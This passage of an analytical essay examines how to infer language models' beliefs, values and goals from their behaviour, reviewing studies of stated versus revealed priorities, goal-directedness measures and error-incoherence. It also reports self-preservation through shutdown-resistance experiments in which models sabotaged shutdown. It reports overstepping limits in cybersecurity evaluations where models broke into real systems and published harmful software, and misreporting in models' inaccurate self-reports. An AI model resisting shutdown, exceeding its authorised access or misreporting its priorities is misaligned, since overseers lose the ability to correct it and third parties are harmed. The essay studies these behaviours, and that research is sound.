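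The first change suggests that the original gap was partly a fault in the measure. Sixteen values make 120 pairs, and every model declined at least 48% of the abstract comparisons once it could. When models had to answer, these weak or undecided comparisons looked like rankings. If Ana has to say whether she values honesty or kindness more, she may answer almost at random, and it would be unfair to call her a hypocrite when she later tells a white lie. The higher correlation covers only the comparisons on which a model gave a definite answer, so it doesn't show that a model's statements predict its choices in general.

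The later fall is even weaker evidence of hypocrisy. Some models declined to choose in nearly all the dilemmas, leaving too few choices to support a reliable ranking. "Depends" may also be the right answer, since whether truthfulness matters more than privacy depends on who is asking and what they will do with the information. A single ranking can't capture that, and these models may have no fixed order of values for either method to find.

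Mahajan and colleagues also tried reminding each model of its stated values by putting its own ranking into its instructions before giving it the dilemmas. If the gap arose because the models weren't applying their stated values when they chose, the reminder should have narrowed it, just as three well-chosen questions at six o'clock might get Ana to the class. The reminder helped a few models a little, but many did worse, including all the Claude models. Liu and colleagues had earlier found that such instructions improved the match between stated values and choices by about 23% with three values but only 4% with six. A reminder may work when the list is short enough to settle a case, but a model given sixteen ranked values still has to work out which of them a dilemma involves.

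### Reports that leave something out

Beliefs can be tested more cleanly than values, because an interpreter can compare a reported probability with what actually happens. Suppose Ana says every week that there is a 50% chance the class is full, but she stays home when it is full and goes when it isn't. If she really thought the chances were even every week, no desire about going to a full or a half-empty class would explain her timing, so she seems to know more than she reports.

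Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another*, turn this idea into a test of language models. If a model's reported probability includes everything it has to go on, then learning its decision should not help anyone predict the outcome:

P(outcome | report, decision) = P(outcome | report)

The test allows the model to want anything and to choose somewhat at random, but it relies on the assumption that the model's desires concern only its action and the outcome. If the class fills up on cold evenings because the room is heated, and Ana hates going out in the cold, she will stay at home when the class is full even if she knows nothing about the places. Yamin and colleagues accept that behaviour can't distinguish this case from real knowledge, and they count both as belief.

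They gave models descriptions of patients and asked for the probability that each patient had heart disease, diabetes, or a particular cause of fever or crying in young children. In a separate conversation, they asked the same model to diagnose the condition, rule it out, or defer the decision. Asking Ana about her chances on Tuesday might change what she does, but a model's answer in one conversation needn't affect its choice in another, which is an advantage of studying models. They tested DeepSeek R1, Llama 4 Scout, and GPT-5 with high and with minimal reasoning, all released in 2025, on 200 patients for each of the four medical problems.

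The reports left something out in all 16 combinations of model and problem. Adding Llama's decision to its report reduced the error in predicting patients' true condition by 15% on average. For the other models the reduction was about 5 or 6%, and for two of them the margin of error included zero.

A second test measured whether decisions moved in the right direction as the reported probability rose. They clearly did in nine of the 16 combinations and clearly moved in the wrong direction in only one, Llama's decisions about fever. This fits *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* (2025), which found that models' decisions were approximately rational given their own reported chances of success at a task. A reported probability can guide a decision even when other things also influence it.

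So these reports are better described as incomplete than as false. The measure may account for part of the omission, because a model that rounds its probabilities, or gives slightly different ones each time, leaves out information without concealing anything. Passing both tests would show that the model behaves like *some* roughly rational agent that believes what it reports. That wouldn't prove that a report is sincere, because, as Yamin and colleagues note, a sufficiently sophisticated deceiver could behave the same way.

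### Whether a model can describe its own priorities

The same team then asked whether models can describe what their decisions aim at. In Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026), *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?*, they use the same four medical problems and models. A model's priorities here consist of three costs: *f* for a false alarm, *m* for a missed disease, and *c* for deferring. If *p* is the probability that the patient is ill, the expected costs are

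diagnose: (1 − *p*) × *f*

rule out: *p* × *m*

defer: *c*

Suppose *p* is 0.15, a false alarm costs 1 and deferring costs 0.5. If a missed disease costs 10, the expected cost is 0.85 for diagnosing the disease, 1.5 for ruling it out and 0.5 for deferring, so deferring is best. If a missed disease costs only 3, ruling it out has an expected cost of 0.45, which is slightly better than deferring. Someone who knows the probabilities can therefore estimate the relative costs from many such decisions. Yamin and colleagues did this by finding the costs that made each model's actual decisions most likely. They also asked each model to state its costs, both in general and for particular patients.

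This is how often each set of costs picked out the decision the model actually made:

| Model | Costs it reported in general | Costs it reported for the particular patient | Costs fitted to its decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 24.2% | 28.0% | 82.2% |
| GPT-5, high reasoning | 58.0% | 57.9% | 74.6% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 54.8% | 60.4% | 61.3% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 41.2% | 32.4% | 73.1% |

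All the models reported that a missed disease was worse, relative to a false alarm, than their decisions implied. Comparing how well the reported and fitted costs predict decisions favours the fitted costs, because the researchers estimated them from those same decisions. Some models also deferred nearly every time on some problems, which makes their decisions easy to predict but reveals little about their priorities. But the self-reports do badly even without the comparison. Picking one of the three options at random would match a third of the decisions, and the costs GPT-5 reported with minimal reasoning matched fewer.

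This is the strongest evidence of a false report in any of the four experiments, though the report needn't involve deceit. A model asked how bad it is to miss a case of heart disease may give the kind of answer found in medical writing, without drawing on anything that shapes its diagnoses. Ellis and Huang found a milder form of this problem in people, with written instructions about lotteries.

The priorities were not very stable, however. When Yamin and colleagues added the model's own reported probability to the request for a decision, the model deferred less, as if it now put a larger penalty on deferring. Penalties refitted to these decisions matched 100% of them for GPT-5 with high reasoning, and at least 85% for every other model. So a model's decisions can be very consistent under one wording of the request and still suggest different priorities under another. An accurate self-report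 would have to specify the wording.

Telling a model which costs to use usually moved the costs implied by its decisions towards those in the instruction, but some fell short, some overshot, and some moved the wrong way. GPT-5's moved the wrong way in 12.5% of cases with high reasoning and 25% with minimal reasoning. That failure alone doesn't show what a model wanted before the instruction, because a person sincerely trying to follow unfamiliar priorities can also misapply them.

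Supplying better information caused a more serious problem for interpretation. The researchers gave models accurate probabilities and tried to predict how much their decisions would improve, assuming that only their beliefs would change. The predictions had a correlation of −0.26 with the actual improvements. When the researchers let the models' priorities change too, and estimated the new priorities from the new decisions, the correlation was 0.75. The news that the class had places was a useful test of Ana only if it didn't change her desires. Better information seems to have changed these models' priorities as well as their beliefs.

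## Telling a missing goal from a missing ability in AI agents

In the medical experiments, a model could diagnose, rule out or defer with equal ease, so its choices were some evidence of its priorities. Many AI systems now work as agents that carry out tasks in many steps. An agent can also fail because it can't do what it is trying to do.

Levine (2026), in *Math for AI safety*, imagines a drone that sets a pizza down in traffic because its map labels the road as the customer's address. This drone has the right goal but a false belief. Other drones might leave a pizza in the same place for different reasons. One might have the goal of blocking the road, and another might know the address but be unable to steer in a strong wind. A third might have an accurate map and good steering, and identify the road correctly, but land there anyway because that information never affects where it lands.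 An engineer would have to repair something different in each case.

### A mouse that usually finds the cheese

*Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) proposes a numerical measure based on Dennett's intentional stance. The measure is how much better we can predict a system's actions by supposing that it pursues a given goal than by supposing that it acts at random. Inverse reinforcement learning looks for the goal that fits best, whereas this method starts with a candidate goal and measures how well it fits.

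Their example is a mouse with cheese either to its left or to its right. Suppose it goes towards the cheese 80% of the time. They don't want only perfect mice to count as goal-directed, so they consider cheese-seekers of every level of competence and use whichever predicts this mouse best. Here that is a cheese-seeker who goes the right way with probability 0.8. The score is the average logarithm of the probability it gave to what the mouse did, minus the same figure for a coin toss:

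0.8 ln 0.8 + 0.2 ln 0.2 − ln 0.5 ≈ 0.19

A mouse that always finds the cheese scores about 0.69, the maximum for a single choice between two options. A mouse that moves at random scores 0.

A mouse that always runs away from the cheese also scores 0.69, because its behaviour is just as closely tied to where the cheese is. Scores add up over decisions, so forty absences in forty weeks would give Ana 40 × 0.69, or about 28, for the goal of attending the class, the same as perfect attendance would. MacDermott and colleagues mention that the score could be made negative when an agent does worse than chance. Ana would then get −28, which makes it look as if she is avoiding the class when she may just prefer staying at home.

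In one experiment, an agent had to reach a goal square in a small simulated world without stepping off a cliff. Its goal-directedness score fell as the researchers made the agent act at random more often. The score also fell when they enlarged the goal from one square to four, even though the agent still chose the best moves, because reaching an easier goal is weaker evidence that the agent was trying to reach it.

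The score also falls if the agent is less able. Another mouse that is just as keen on cheese but has a poor sense of smell, and so goes the right way only 60% of the time, would score 0.02. Researchers could allow for this by modelling the mouse's choice as a response to what it smells instead of to where the cheese is, but they would have to find out what it smells. MacDermott and colleagues say that a low score shows a lack of evidence for the goal and needn't mean that the goal is absent. They also warn against scoring a language model on the text it produces, since almost any behaviour fits the goal of behaving in just that way. Armstrong and Mindermann's person who wants, at every moment, to do exactly what she does would get the highest possible score.

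### Comparing an agent with what it could have done

Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, adjust for ability. For them, an agent is goal-directed to the extent that it uses the abilities it has to achieve the goal it was given. Their measure is

(actual − random) / (achievable − random)

where "actual" is how well the agent does on average, "random" is how well it would do by acting at random, and "achievable" is the best that anything with its abilities could do. If random behaviour earns 10, the agent earns 16 and its abilities would allow 20, it scores (16 − 10)/(20 − 10) = 0.6. If a weaker agent could earn at most 16 and does so, it scores 1. The two agents have done equally well, but only one of them has done its best.

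The difficulty is finding out what an agent could have achieved. Everitt and colleagues gave language models a text simulation of toy blocks between 5 and 10 cm high and asked them to build the tallest possible tower from two blocks. A model could measure a block as often as it liked, but each reading had a typical error of 10%. Averaging sixteen readings would cut that to 2.5%. In a separate test, the researchers asked each model only for the height of one block and recorded its error. They then simulated 10,000 attempts at the tower by an agent that made errors of that size and always stacked the two blocks that seemed tallest. They used the average height of those towers as their estimate of what the model could achieve.

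Another task was to divide the blocks between two towers of nearly equal height. There were never more than five blocks, so there were at most fifteen ways to divide them. In a harder version, the model had to build the towers while a fifth of its actions went wrong at random and stray passages from Wikipedia interrupted it. In the hardest version, it also had to measure the blocks itself.

Most of the eight models fell short of a full score, especially when they had to gather information. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest. Every model measured each block fewer times when measuring was only one step in a larger task. GPT-4o was nearly perfect at building towers when told what to build but did no better than the others when it also had to decide what to build, which lowered its score. The length of the larger task's text didn't explain these drops.

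Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each block once, wrote that it should probably take several measurements, and added, "However, for now, I'll proceed". It then built a poor tower. This is much like Ana saying from the sofa that she ought to be in class. But companies may also train models to keep their answers short and finish promptly, as Everitt and colleagues point out, and their formula measures only how far a model pursues the goal in its instructions. A score of 0.6 could come from a model with only a weak goal of building tall towers, or from one with a stronger goal of building them and a competing goal of finishing quickly. Gemini 2.0 Flash did better when told to "really go for it" and worse when told that its answer didn't matter, but even with encouragement it fell well short of what its abilities allowed.

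The method assumes that a model tries harder on the small tests than on the large task. If it makes equally little effort on both, the researchers will underestimate what it can do. An agent that could have earned 20 will seem capable of earning only 16, and its score will rise from 0.6 to 1. As a partial check, Everitt and colleagues had models build a tower of fifteen blocks that collapsed partway. Models with higher scores were generally more willing to start again, but the Gemini models didn't fit the pattern.

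All these models, which include GPT-3.5, are now old; the researchers tested them in March and April 2025. *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners* (Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp, 2025) reports that GPT-3.5 solved none of its planning problems, while Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 245 out of 360, compared with 234 for the best specialised planning program. Newer models wouldn't necessarily score higher on the block towers, though. Greater ability also raises what is achievable, so a very capable model that took one measurement and moved on would score badly.

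### Knowing what is wrong and still doing badly

Researchers call it a "knowing-doing gap" when a model states the right thing to do and then does something else. Schmied, Bornschein and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs are Greedy Agents*, studied this gap in Google's small Gemma 2 models, using a row of buttons that gave different average rewards. To find the best button, a player sometimes has to press one it has hardly tried. The models reasoned correctly 87% of the time, but in 64% of those cases they pressed whichever button had given the best rewards so far. Further training that rewarded good results narrowed the gap.

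Some cases that go by this name are failures of ability. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes models that can write a correct program to solve a problem but make mistakes when they work through the steps themselves. Giving them a tool that runs the program removes the difficulty. Similarly, someone who can explain long division may still make a mistake when doing it, and we wouldn't conclude that they didn't want the right answer. Pressing one button rather than another takes no such skill, so a missing ability is a less natural explanation of what the Gemma models did.

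Newer models show a gap too. Deb and Krishnan (2026), in *STOCKTAKE*, put four models in charge of ordering stock for an imaginary electronics importer for 26 weeks. Problems such as a congested port or a failing supplier arose without any announcement, and the models had to infer them from signs such as longer waits for a berth. With every order, a model also had to write down what it thought was happening. The researchers compared its total costs with those of a simple rule that ignored all the signs, and with those of a program that saw the same signs and calculated probabilities from them exactly:

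(rule's cost − model's cost) / (rule's cost − program's cost)

This resembles Everitt and colleagues' formula, but it measures success against a program's performance rather than what the model itself could achieve, so a model that used its full ability could still score badly.

| | Problems noticed | Score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 88% | 0.62 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 88% | 0.49 |
| Grok 4.5 | 87% | −0.13 |
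| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 84% | −0.23 |

All four models usually detected a problem within a week, yet two of them spent more overall than the rule that did not detect problems. During long disruptions, the models ran out of stock in 34–43% of the weeks in which they had correctly identified a problem. That figure overstates the gap between identifying a problem and responding to it, because a problem severe enough to detect is also more likely to cause a shortage, and a shortage may result from an order placed weeks earlier.

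In one run, Claude Sonnet 5 recognised that the port was congested, but it counted 104 units on their way to the warehouse as stock it could rely on, and ordered nothing even though it had run out. In another, DeepSeek-V4-Pro identified a two-week canal closure but bought so much protection against it that it was still paying after the closure ended. Deb and Krishnan class both as failures to act well on a correct belief. However, Claude also wrote that ordering more would only add to an oversized pipeline. It was right about the port but mistaken about how to respond, and given that mistaken belief, its inaction was apparently appropriate in Cherniak's sense. Nothing in either record suggests that the model didn't want to keep costs down.

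### Reading an agent's map

If a researcher is sure of an agent's goal, she can sometimes work out its beliefs from what it does. Levine gives the example of an agent that wants to cure patients and must choose between two treatments. Suppose each treatment works only on one type of patient, and the researcher varies the proportion *α* who are of the first type. If the agent changes from the second treatment to the first when *α* reaches 0.25, the two must seem equally good to it at that point:

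0.25 × *a* = 0.75 × *b*

so it treats the first cure rate, *a*, as three times the second, *b*. Jonathan Richens and Tom Everitt have proved that a general version of this method recovers an agent's picture of how causes work in its surroundings, provided that the goal is known and the agent does nearly as well as possible across many changes to those surroundings. An agent whose goal is in doubt, or that keeps failing, doesn't meet those conditions.

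Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, examined the agent's internal activity instead. They asked GPT-OSS-20B, a language model whose internal activity anyone can inspect, to navigate to a goal square on grids drawn in text. They then trained probes to decode the model's map of the grid from that activity. The decoded map was right about roughly 70% of squares. It was vague about walls, but usually placed the agent and the goal within two squares of their true positions.

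The researchers then found that, on average, 57.9% of the moves that were wrong on the real grid would have been right on the decoded map. These look like the mistakes of an agent that has the goal but a false belief about where things are. Some matches must be luck, though, because on an open grid two of the four directions often lead towards the goal. The real grid also generally predicted the agent's moves better than the decoded map did, which is odd if the map shows what the agent believes. Arghal and colleagues attribute this to having picked a single most likely position for the agent and the goal. The decoded maps did better when they allowed several positions, but that also makes a move more likely to suit at least one of them.

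They also put a key in some mazes. When the key opened a door on the way to the goal, the agent fetched it and succeeded every time. When there was no door, the key was useless, but the agent still picked it up in 17% of runs, and three quarters of its wrong moves were towards the key. It reached the goal in nearly all these runs, so it had the necessary ability. Arghal and colleagues suspect that it had learned to associate keys with progress in games. An interpreter could call this a competing desire for keys or a habit that interferes with the desire to reach the goal, and a few mazes are too little evidence to tell which.

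### Acting against a belief and being uncertain

Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *The Belief-Action Gap in Language Model Agents*, went on to separate two ways in which the same model could lose out. Suppose Ana thinks there is a 70% chance that her class has moved to the north building and a 30% chance that it has moved to the south building, and finding it is worth 10 to her. Going north has an expected value of 7. If she knew where the class was, she could count on 10, so being uncertain costs her 3. If she goes south, which has an expected value of 3, she loses another 4 by acting against her own belief:

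10 − 3 = (7 − 3) + (10 − 7) = 4 + 3

Okcu and colleagues use the term "belief-action gap" for the loss a model incurs by acting against its beliefs. They estimated the model's beliefs with probes and inferred how much it valued each situation from its moves. The data came from 3,194 moves on a grid with a key and a locked door. They calculated the gap twice, once for the move the model gave when it had to answer immediately and once for the move it made after reasoning in writing.

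| Average loss | Before reasoning | After reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| From acting against the estimated belief | 0.467 | 0.268 |
| From being uncertain | 0.214 | 0.314 |
| Total | 0.681 | 0.582 |

The total fell by only 15%, but the belief-action gap fell by 43%. Reasoning seems to have brought the model's moves closer to its estimated beliefs, but those beliefs became harder to read with the probes. In situations not included in their training, the probes identified the agent's exact location 34.8% of the time before reasoning and 13.1% afterwards.

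That blurring may account for part of the improvement. If Ana thought the two buildings equally likely, going south would no longer go against her belief, and the whole loss of 5 would count as uncertainty. A vaguer probe result can shrink the gap in the same way, even if the agent behaves no differently. The gap also fell among moves for which every probe result was correct, but even there the estimated beliefs were less definite after reasoning.

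The inferred values are a weaker part of the calculation. They predicted 29.2% of new moves before reasoning and 45.2% after it, compared with 25% for guessing among four directions. Saying that a move goes against an agent's values means little if the inferred values hardly predict its moves. In a separate four-room maze, the same method predicted 45.4% of the agent's moves, but 96% of the best moves when the researchers trained it on those instead. The model's internal activity therefore contained enough information to rank moves well by the task's standards, but the method found no ranking that fit the agent's actual moves nearly as well.

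Three cases don't depend on the inferred values. In each, the model walked into a wall, but when Okcu and colleagues asked about that direction, it correctly reported that the way was blocked. It is hard to think of a goal that walking into the wall would serve. These are the clearest examples of a missing step from belief to action, but there are only three, and the researchers asked about the wall separately from requesting a move, so the question may have brought out information that the model didn't use when it moved. Elga and Rayo would say that the model had the information for answering questions but not for moving.

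The model's written reasoning affected its moves far more than the internal activity that the probes read. Okcu and colleagues interrupted the reasoning and added a sentence saying that the model's second choice was correct. If the model had given its first choice a probability below 70%, it switched every time, whereas a neutral sentence changed its preference in only 9.6% of cases. They also tried to steer the model by editing internal activity that predicted how decided it was. One such edit produced the intended move in 3.6% of cases, no more often than a random edit of the same size. Other edits might work, but finding information with a probe doesn't show that the agent uses it.

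### Whether goals are in the eye of the beholder

Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, argue that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively. In their view, a score shows only how well a system fits the formal model a researcher has chosen for it.

Some of their examples involve goals that an agent can't affect. If there is no cheese in the maze, a mouse that is looking for cheese does no better than one that wanders at random. If a black hole will swallow the mouse whichever way it turns, a mouse that wants to reach the black hole can't do better than chance either. Rajcic and Søgaard conclude that, unless researchers qualify it, MacDermott and colleagues' definition makes any agent goal-directed towards anything outside its influence. But MacDermott and colleagues prove that the score for such a goal is 0. In Everitt and colleagues' formula,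 actual, random and achievable performance would all be the same, say 10, which gives

(10 − 10) / (10 − 10) = 0/0

and so no score at all. That seems right. Ana's absence on a Tuesday when there is no class is no more informative than her absences with a broken ankle. Rajcic and Søgaard themselves treat these as technical problems, and think that adjusting for ability could solve some of them.

It is hard to know how precisely to describe an agent's goal. A mouse that runs to the cheese may want that piece, any cheese, or just not to be hungry. When MacDermott and colleagues enlarged the goal in their experiment to several squares, the agent headed for the nearest ones, so its behaviour fitted the narrower goal of reaching those squares better than the goal they had given it.

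Changing the situation can often decide between such descriptions. For example, one can feed the mouse first or replace the cheese with something else yellow. Levine suggests connecting a thermostat to an air conditioner instead of a heater. The thermostat will then keep cooling a room that is already too cold, which nobody who wanted to be warm would do. No series of tests will rule out every alternative, but the ones it rules out are the same for every observer.

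Rajcic and Søgaard also consider two mice competing for one piece of cheese. The best move for each depends on what the other will do, and the calculation grows exponentially with the number of possible decisions. This is a serious practical limit on measuring agents that work among people and other agents. But it doesn't make the mice's goals depend on the observer, just as we can tell that chess players want to win even though nobody can calculate the best move in most positions.

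Rajcic and Søgaard offer an experiment as evidence against looking for goals inside a system. They trained up to 1,000 simple neural networks, each on one of two sorting tasks, and then trained a classifier to tell from a network's internal settings which task it had learned. The classifier did no better than chance. They infer that very different internal arrangements can serve the same goal, so that there is no common pattern for a probe to find. But a network's settings determine everything it does, and one could presumably identify its task by giving it examples of both and seeing which it sorted correctly. The settings therefore contained the information, even though the classifiers failed to extract it. The experiment is a good reason not to expect one probe to work on every system, but it is less relevant to Arghal and colleagues, who trained their probes on the activity of a single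 model.

Their most general argument is that anyone who follows Dennett has already given up objective measurement, because several interpretations of a system may predict it equally well. *The Veto Variable* (2026) replies that measures like MacDermott and colleagues' make the interpretation explicit, since each score is relative to a stated goal. I think this is mostly right. A passenger's speed is also relative, to the train or to the ground, but we can measure it objectively once we specify which. Likewise, two researchers who agree on the goal, the possible actions and the agent's abilities should get the same score. They may still disagree about which goals to try, and a high score for one goal doesn't show that the agent has that goal, because another might score just as high.

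Rajcic and Søgaard accept that such measures can be useful if researchers state their assumptions. But they would rather put agents in realistic simulations and look for features such as persistence, without assuming any mental states. Simulations could well reveal dangerous behaviour that a block-tower task would not. However, researchers who look for persistence still have to decide what an agent is persisting in doing. For example, an agent that tries the same locked door forty times may be trying to get out or testing the lock.

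## Whether AI misbehaviour shows a wrong goal or no steady goal

When an AI system acts against the aims it professes, it may be steadily pursuing a different aim, or it may have no aim that lasts from one attempt to the next. It may also be unable to do what it aims to do, like a drone that can't steer in the wind. A system with a steady wrong goal is likely to pursue it in new situations and work around people who get in the way, whereas a system with no steady goal is more likely to cause accidents that serve no common aim.

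A single incident can't show whether an AI system has a wrong goal or no steady goal. Suppose an assistant program is supposed to remind Ana about her class at seven, but one evening it reminds her at nine. It might choose nine every time, or choose times almost at random. Researchers can check by running the program repeatedly from the same starting point, which they couldn't do with a person.

### Two ways of being two hours out

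Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, use repeated runs to split a system's average squared error into two parts:

error = bias² + variance

Bias is the distance between the system's average answer and the right one. Variance is how widely its answers spread around that average. Hägele and colleagues call variance divided by error "error-incoherence". It is 0 if the system makes the same mistake every time, and 1 if its mistakes cancel out on average.

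Suppose one assistant always reminds Ana at nine instead of seven, while another reminds her at five half the time and at nine the other half. Both are always off by two hours, so both have a squared error of 2² = 4.

| | Average time | Bias² | Variance | Error | Incoherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always nine | 9 | 4 | 0 | 4 | 0 |
| Five or nine | 7 | 0 | 4 | 4 | 1 |

If someone sees only one reminder, the average is the time the assistant chose for it, so the measured variance is 0 and all the error looks like bias. A single incident will therefore look as if a steady wrong goal caused it, whatever the actual cause.

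Hägele and colleagues ran each task about thirty times on models from 2025, including Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family. The tasks included science questions, software repairs, and safety questions, such as whether a model would accept changes to its goals. When they repeatedly asked Sonnet 4 the same two-choice question about being disconnected, it switched answers almost every time. They picked this example because it was among the most variable, but anyone who had asked only once could have formed a firm but baseless view of whether the model minds being switched off.

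On every kind of task, incoherence rose as models reasoned longer or took more actions. Models usually reason longer on harder questions, so Hägele and colleagues also compared attempts at the same question. Attempts with more reasoning than usual were about as accurate as shorter ones but considerably more incoherent.

The effect of model size was less consistent. Larger Qwen3 models were less incoherent than smaller ones on easy questions, but on the hardest questions incoherence stayed level or rose with size, and that trend was noisy. Hägele and colleagues also trained small models to imitate a program that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a bowl-shaped surface. As these models grew, their bias fell much faster than their variance, which means they learned where to go sooner than they learned to move there reliably.

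Hägele and colleagues take these results as evidence that future failures may look more like industrial accidents than like an AI pursuing goals it was not trained to have. Their example is an AI that intends to run a nuclear power plant but gets distracted by French poetry.

### What the measure can miss

Scattered results can come from a steady goal. Someone who wants to win at rock-paper-scissors should vary her moves unpredictably, and a saboteur could give a different wrong answer each time. If Ana were determined to avoid her class, she might spend one Tuesday at the cinema, another with her sister and a third on the sofa. An interpreter who records where she went would find no pattern, though he would find a steady one if he recorded whether she attended. Consistent results can also occur without a goal, as when a broken program answers "B" to every question and so has an incoherence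 of 0.

There is also an arithmetical problem when an outcome is simply a pass or a failure, as it was for each test of the software repairs. If a system fails with probability *p*, its error is *p*, its bias² is *p*² and its variance is *p*(1 − *p*). Its incoherence is therefore

*p*(1 − *p*) / *p* = 1 − *p*

so rarer failures automatically count as more incoherent. If Ana misses all forty classes, her incoherence is 0. If she misses only four, it is 0.9, although the same dread of classrooms may have caused all four absences. This probably doesn't explain the result about length, because models tended to fail more often on the questions they reasoned about longest, which would push incoherence down. But it does mean that a system which rarely pursues a bad goal can have a very high score. After criticism, Hägele and colleagues revised their summary to stress that the measure describes the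 make-up of a system's errors and not how many it makes.

The result about length may have another explanation. For some questions, a short argument may make only one answer look plausible, while longer arguments can support several. Answers from longer attempts would then vary more because of the question, whichever model was answering it. Comparing attempts at the same question doesn't rule this out.

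The biggest limitation of Hägele and colleagues' experiments is that they measure wrong answers, which need not come from wrong goals. Nobody supposes that a model wanted to get a chemistry question wrong. They chose such tasks because measuring bias requires a known right answer, and they acknowledge that this limits what they can say about hidden or open-ended aims. They also warn that bias may come to dominate as models improve if developers reward the wrong thing. Their experiments are good evidence that long tasks make models less consistent, but much weaker evidence about what a model is doing when it breaks into a computer or disables an off switch. To study that, investigators have had to look at particular cases.

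### Refusing to be switched off

In 2025 the research group Palisade Research reported that some models resisted being shut down. The group gave each model a series of maths problems and warned it partway through that asking for the next one would shut down its machine. Some models, most often OpenAI's o3, sabotaged the shutdown and carried on. This behaviour can look like a desire to survive.

Researchers at Google DeepMind suspected that the instructions were to blame, since they required the models both to finish the problems and to allow the shutdown. They built a similar test for Gemini 2.5 Pro, ran each version 1,000 times, and counted how often the model complied immediately.

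| What the researchers told the model | Complied at once |
|---|---|
| Nothing in advance about a shutdown | 7% |
| A shutdown message may come, and it must comply | 84% |
| Complying takes precedence over all other instructions | 100% |
| The same, and it will be wiped and replaced by a newer model | 100% |
| To shut down only after it had finished the problems | 100% |

The 7% makes the first version look worse than it was, because the researchers counted anything other than immediate compliance as a failure, including an attempt to hand in the answers early.

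The last two rows best distinguish the explanations. If Gemini had been trying to survive, the threat of being wiped should have made it resist more, and finishing the problems first should have made little difference. If it was trying to finish its work, the threat shouldn't have mattered, and finishing first should have removed the resistance. The results matched the second explanation. Its written reasoning also supported that explanation. In 89% of the runs where it had advance warning and still didn't comply, its reasoning raised the possibility that the shutdown message was part of the challenge.

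A clear instruction could outweigh a weak wish to survive without removing it, much as Ana might want to go to her class but stay at work because her manager told her to. The researchers accepted this and concluded only that the test was too sensitive to wording to detect such a wish. Palisade also found that the clearer instruction didn't end the resistance in every model. Its later paper, *Incomplete Tasks Induce Shutdown Resistance in Some Frontier LLMs*, covers more than 100,000 trials on thirteen models. Wording mattered there too. Contrary to what one might expect, models were less likely to obey the instruction to allow shutdown when it appeared in their standing instructions than when it came in the user's message.

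The two groups disagree less than it seems, because Palisade also attributed the behaviour largely to a drive to finish the task. Some people find that explanation reassuring, since a developer can tell a model which instruction comes first. Others point out that staying switched on helps with almost any task. A model could therefore resist shutdown in many situations while wanting something different in each, and an interpreter would see steady behaviour even though the model had no steady goal.

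### Believing it was only an exercise

In the second case the models did real damage. Anthropic was testing its Claude models' skill at cyberattacks in a set of exercises. The instructions said there was no internet access, but a mistake in the set-up had left the models connected, and some of them broke into the systems of real organisations. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) disclosed the first three incidents in July. At that stage the company thought the models had attacked real targets because they took the targets to be part of the exercise, as the models had repeatedly written in their reasoning.

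In September, Anthropic withdrew that reading in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*. It said it should not have made such strong claims about what Claude believed based on what Claude said it believed. It now thought the models had reasoned in a biased way about whether the internet was real and had pursued the task recklessly.

The most serious incident involved Claude Mythos 5, which published harmful software in a public repository and then entered a security company's database. Anthropic first checked whether the model could recognise the real internet. It showed the pieces of evidence from the incident one at a time to separate copies of Mythos 5, which judged 79% of them to come from real systems. During the incident, the model's reasoning clearly identified the systems as real at about 1% of its steps. The model was therefore able to recognise real systems,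 but something about the situation kept it from using that ability.

Investigators then tested whether the belief was driving the behaviour. They went back to the point just before the model committed to its plan, strengthened the evidence that the internet was real, and reran the model from there many times. The share of runs in which it wrote that the target might be real rose from about 11% to 88%, but it still went ahead in about 45% of runs, much the same as before. In one run it wrote that the target was either real or a very complete simulation, and added "proceeding regardless".

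Like telling Ana that the class has places, this tested for a false belief, and the result suggests that such a belief wasn't the whole explanation. But the correction was only partial, since the model could accept that the target "might be real" and still think a simulation more likely. When the investigators inserted a line stating that the target was live on the public internet, the model never published the software by the original route, though in 22% of runs it looked for a simulated way to do it. So the belief did matter, but it took near-certainty that the target was real to stop the model from using that route. Acting on a belief like this can still be reckless, as it is when someone fires a gun into a hedge because he is fairly sure nobody is behind it.

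The model's answers to questions were less informative. It acknowledged possible real-world harm in 13% of replies when asked normally and in 27% when told that its operators wouldn't read the reply. When it acknowledged some risk and the investigators asked why it was continuing, it retracted the acknowledgement 56% of the time and stopped or scaled down its actions only 7% of the time. These answers can't all have been honest reports of a settled belief. The model may have been concealing what it believed, or it may have had no settled belief. Anthropic's tools for reading the model's internal activity gave only weak evidence either way.

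Mythos 5's misbehaviour doesn't fit neatly under either a wrong goal or no steady goal. It worked at the exercise for more than 1,800 steps, so it had a steady goal, and Anthropic found no sign of any goal beyond the one it had been given. But it didn't keep to its limits consistently. When the investigators reminded it which systems it was allowed to touch, it stopped at once in 90% of runs if the reminder was the last thing it had read, but in only 40% if it had taken three more turns since.

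The same methods led to different readings of the other models. Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that its target was a real company but assumed it had permission to attack because the company shared the fictional target's name. When investigators added clues that nobody had authorised the attack, it attacked much less often. A mistaken belief therefore explains more of its behaviour, although it was careless not to check. An unreleased research model did test whether the internet was real, wrongly decided that it was a replica, and stopped when it discovered the truth. Its mistake looks honest, but it usually kept attacking when investigators reran it, so its decision to stop may have been luck, and a single run can make a model look better or worse than it is.

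These readings are Anthropic's account of its own products, and the evaluation group METR has agreed to investigate independently. The reruns also began partway through, with the model's earlier misconduct already in its context, which may have encouraged it to continue. Comparisons between reruns are more trustworthy than the percentages, since every version started with the same history.

### The chimpanzee and the swan

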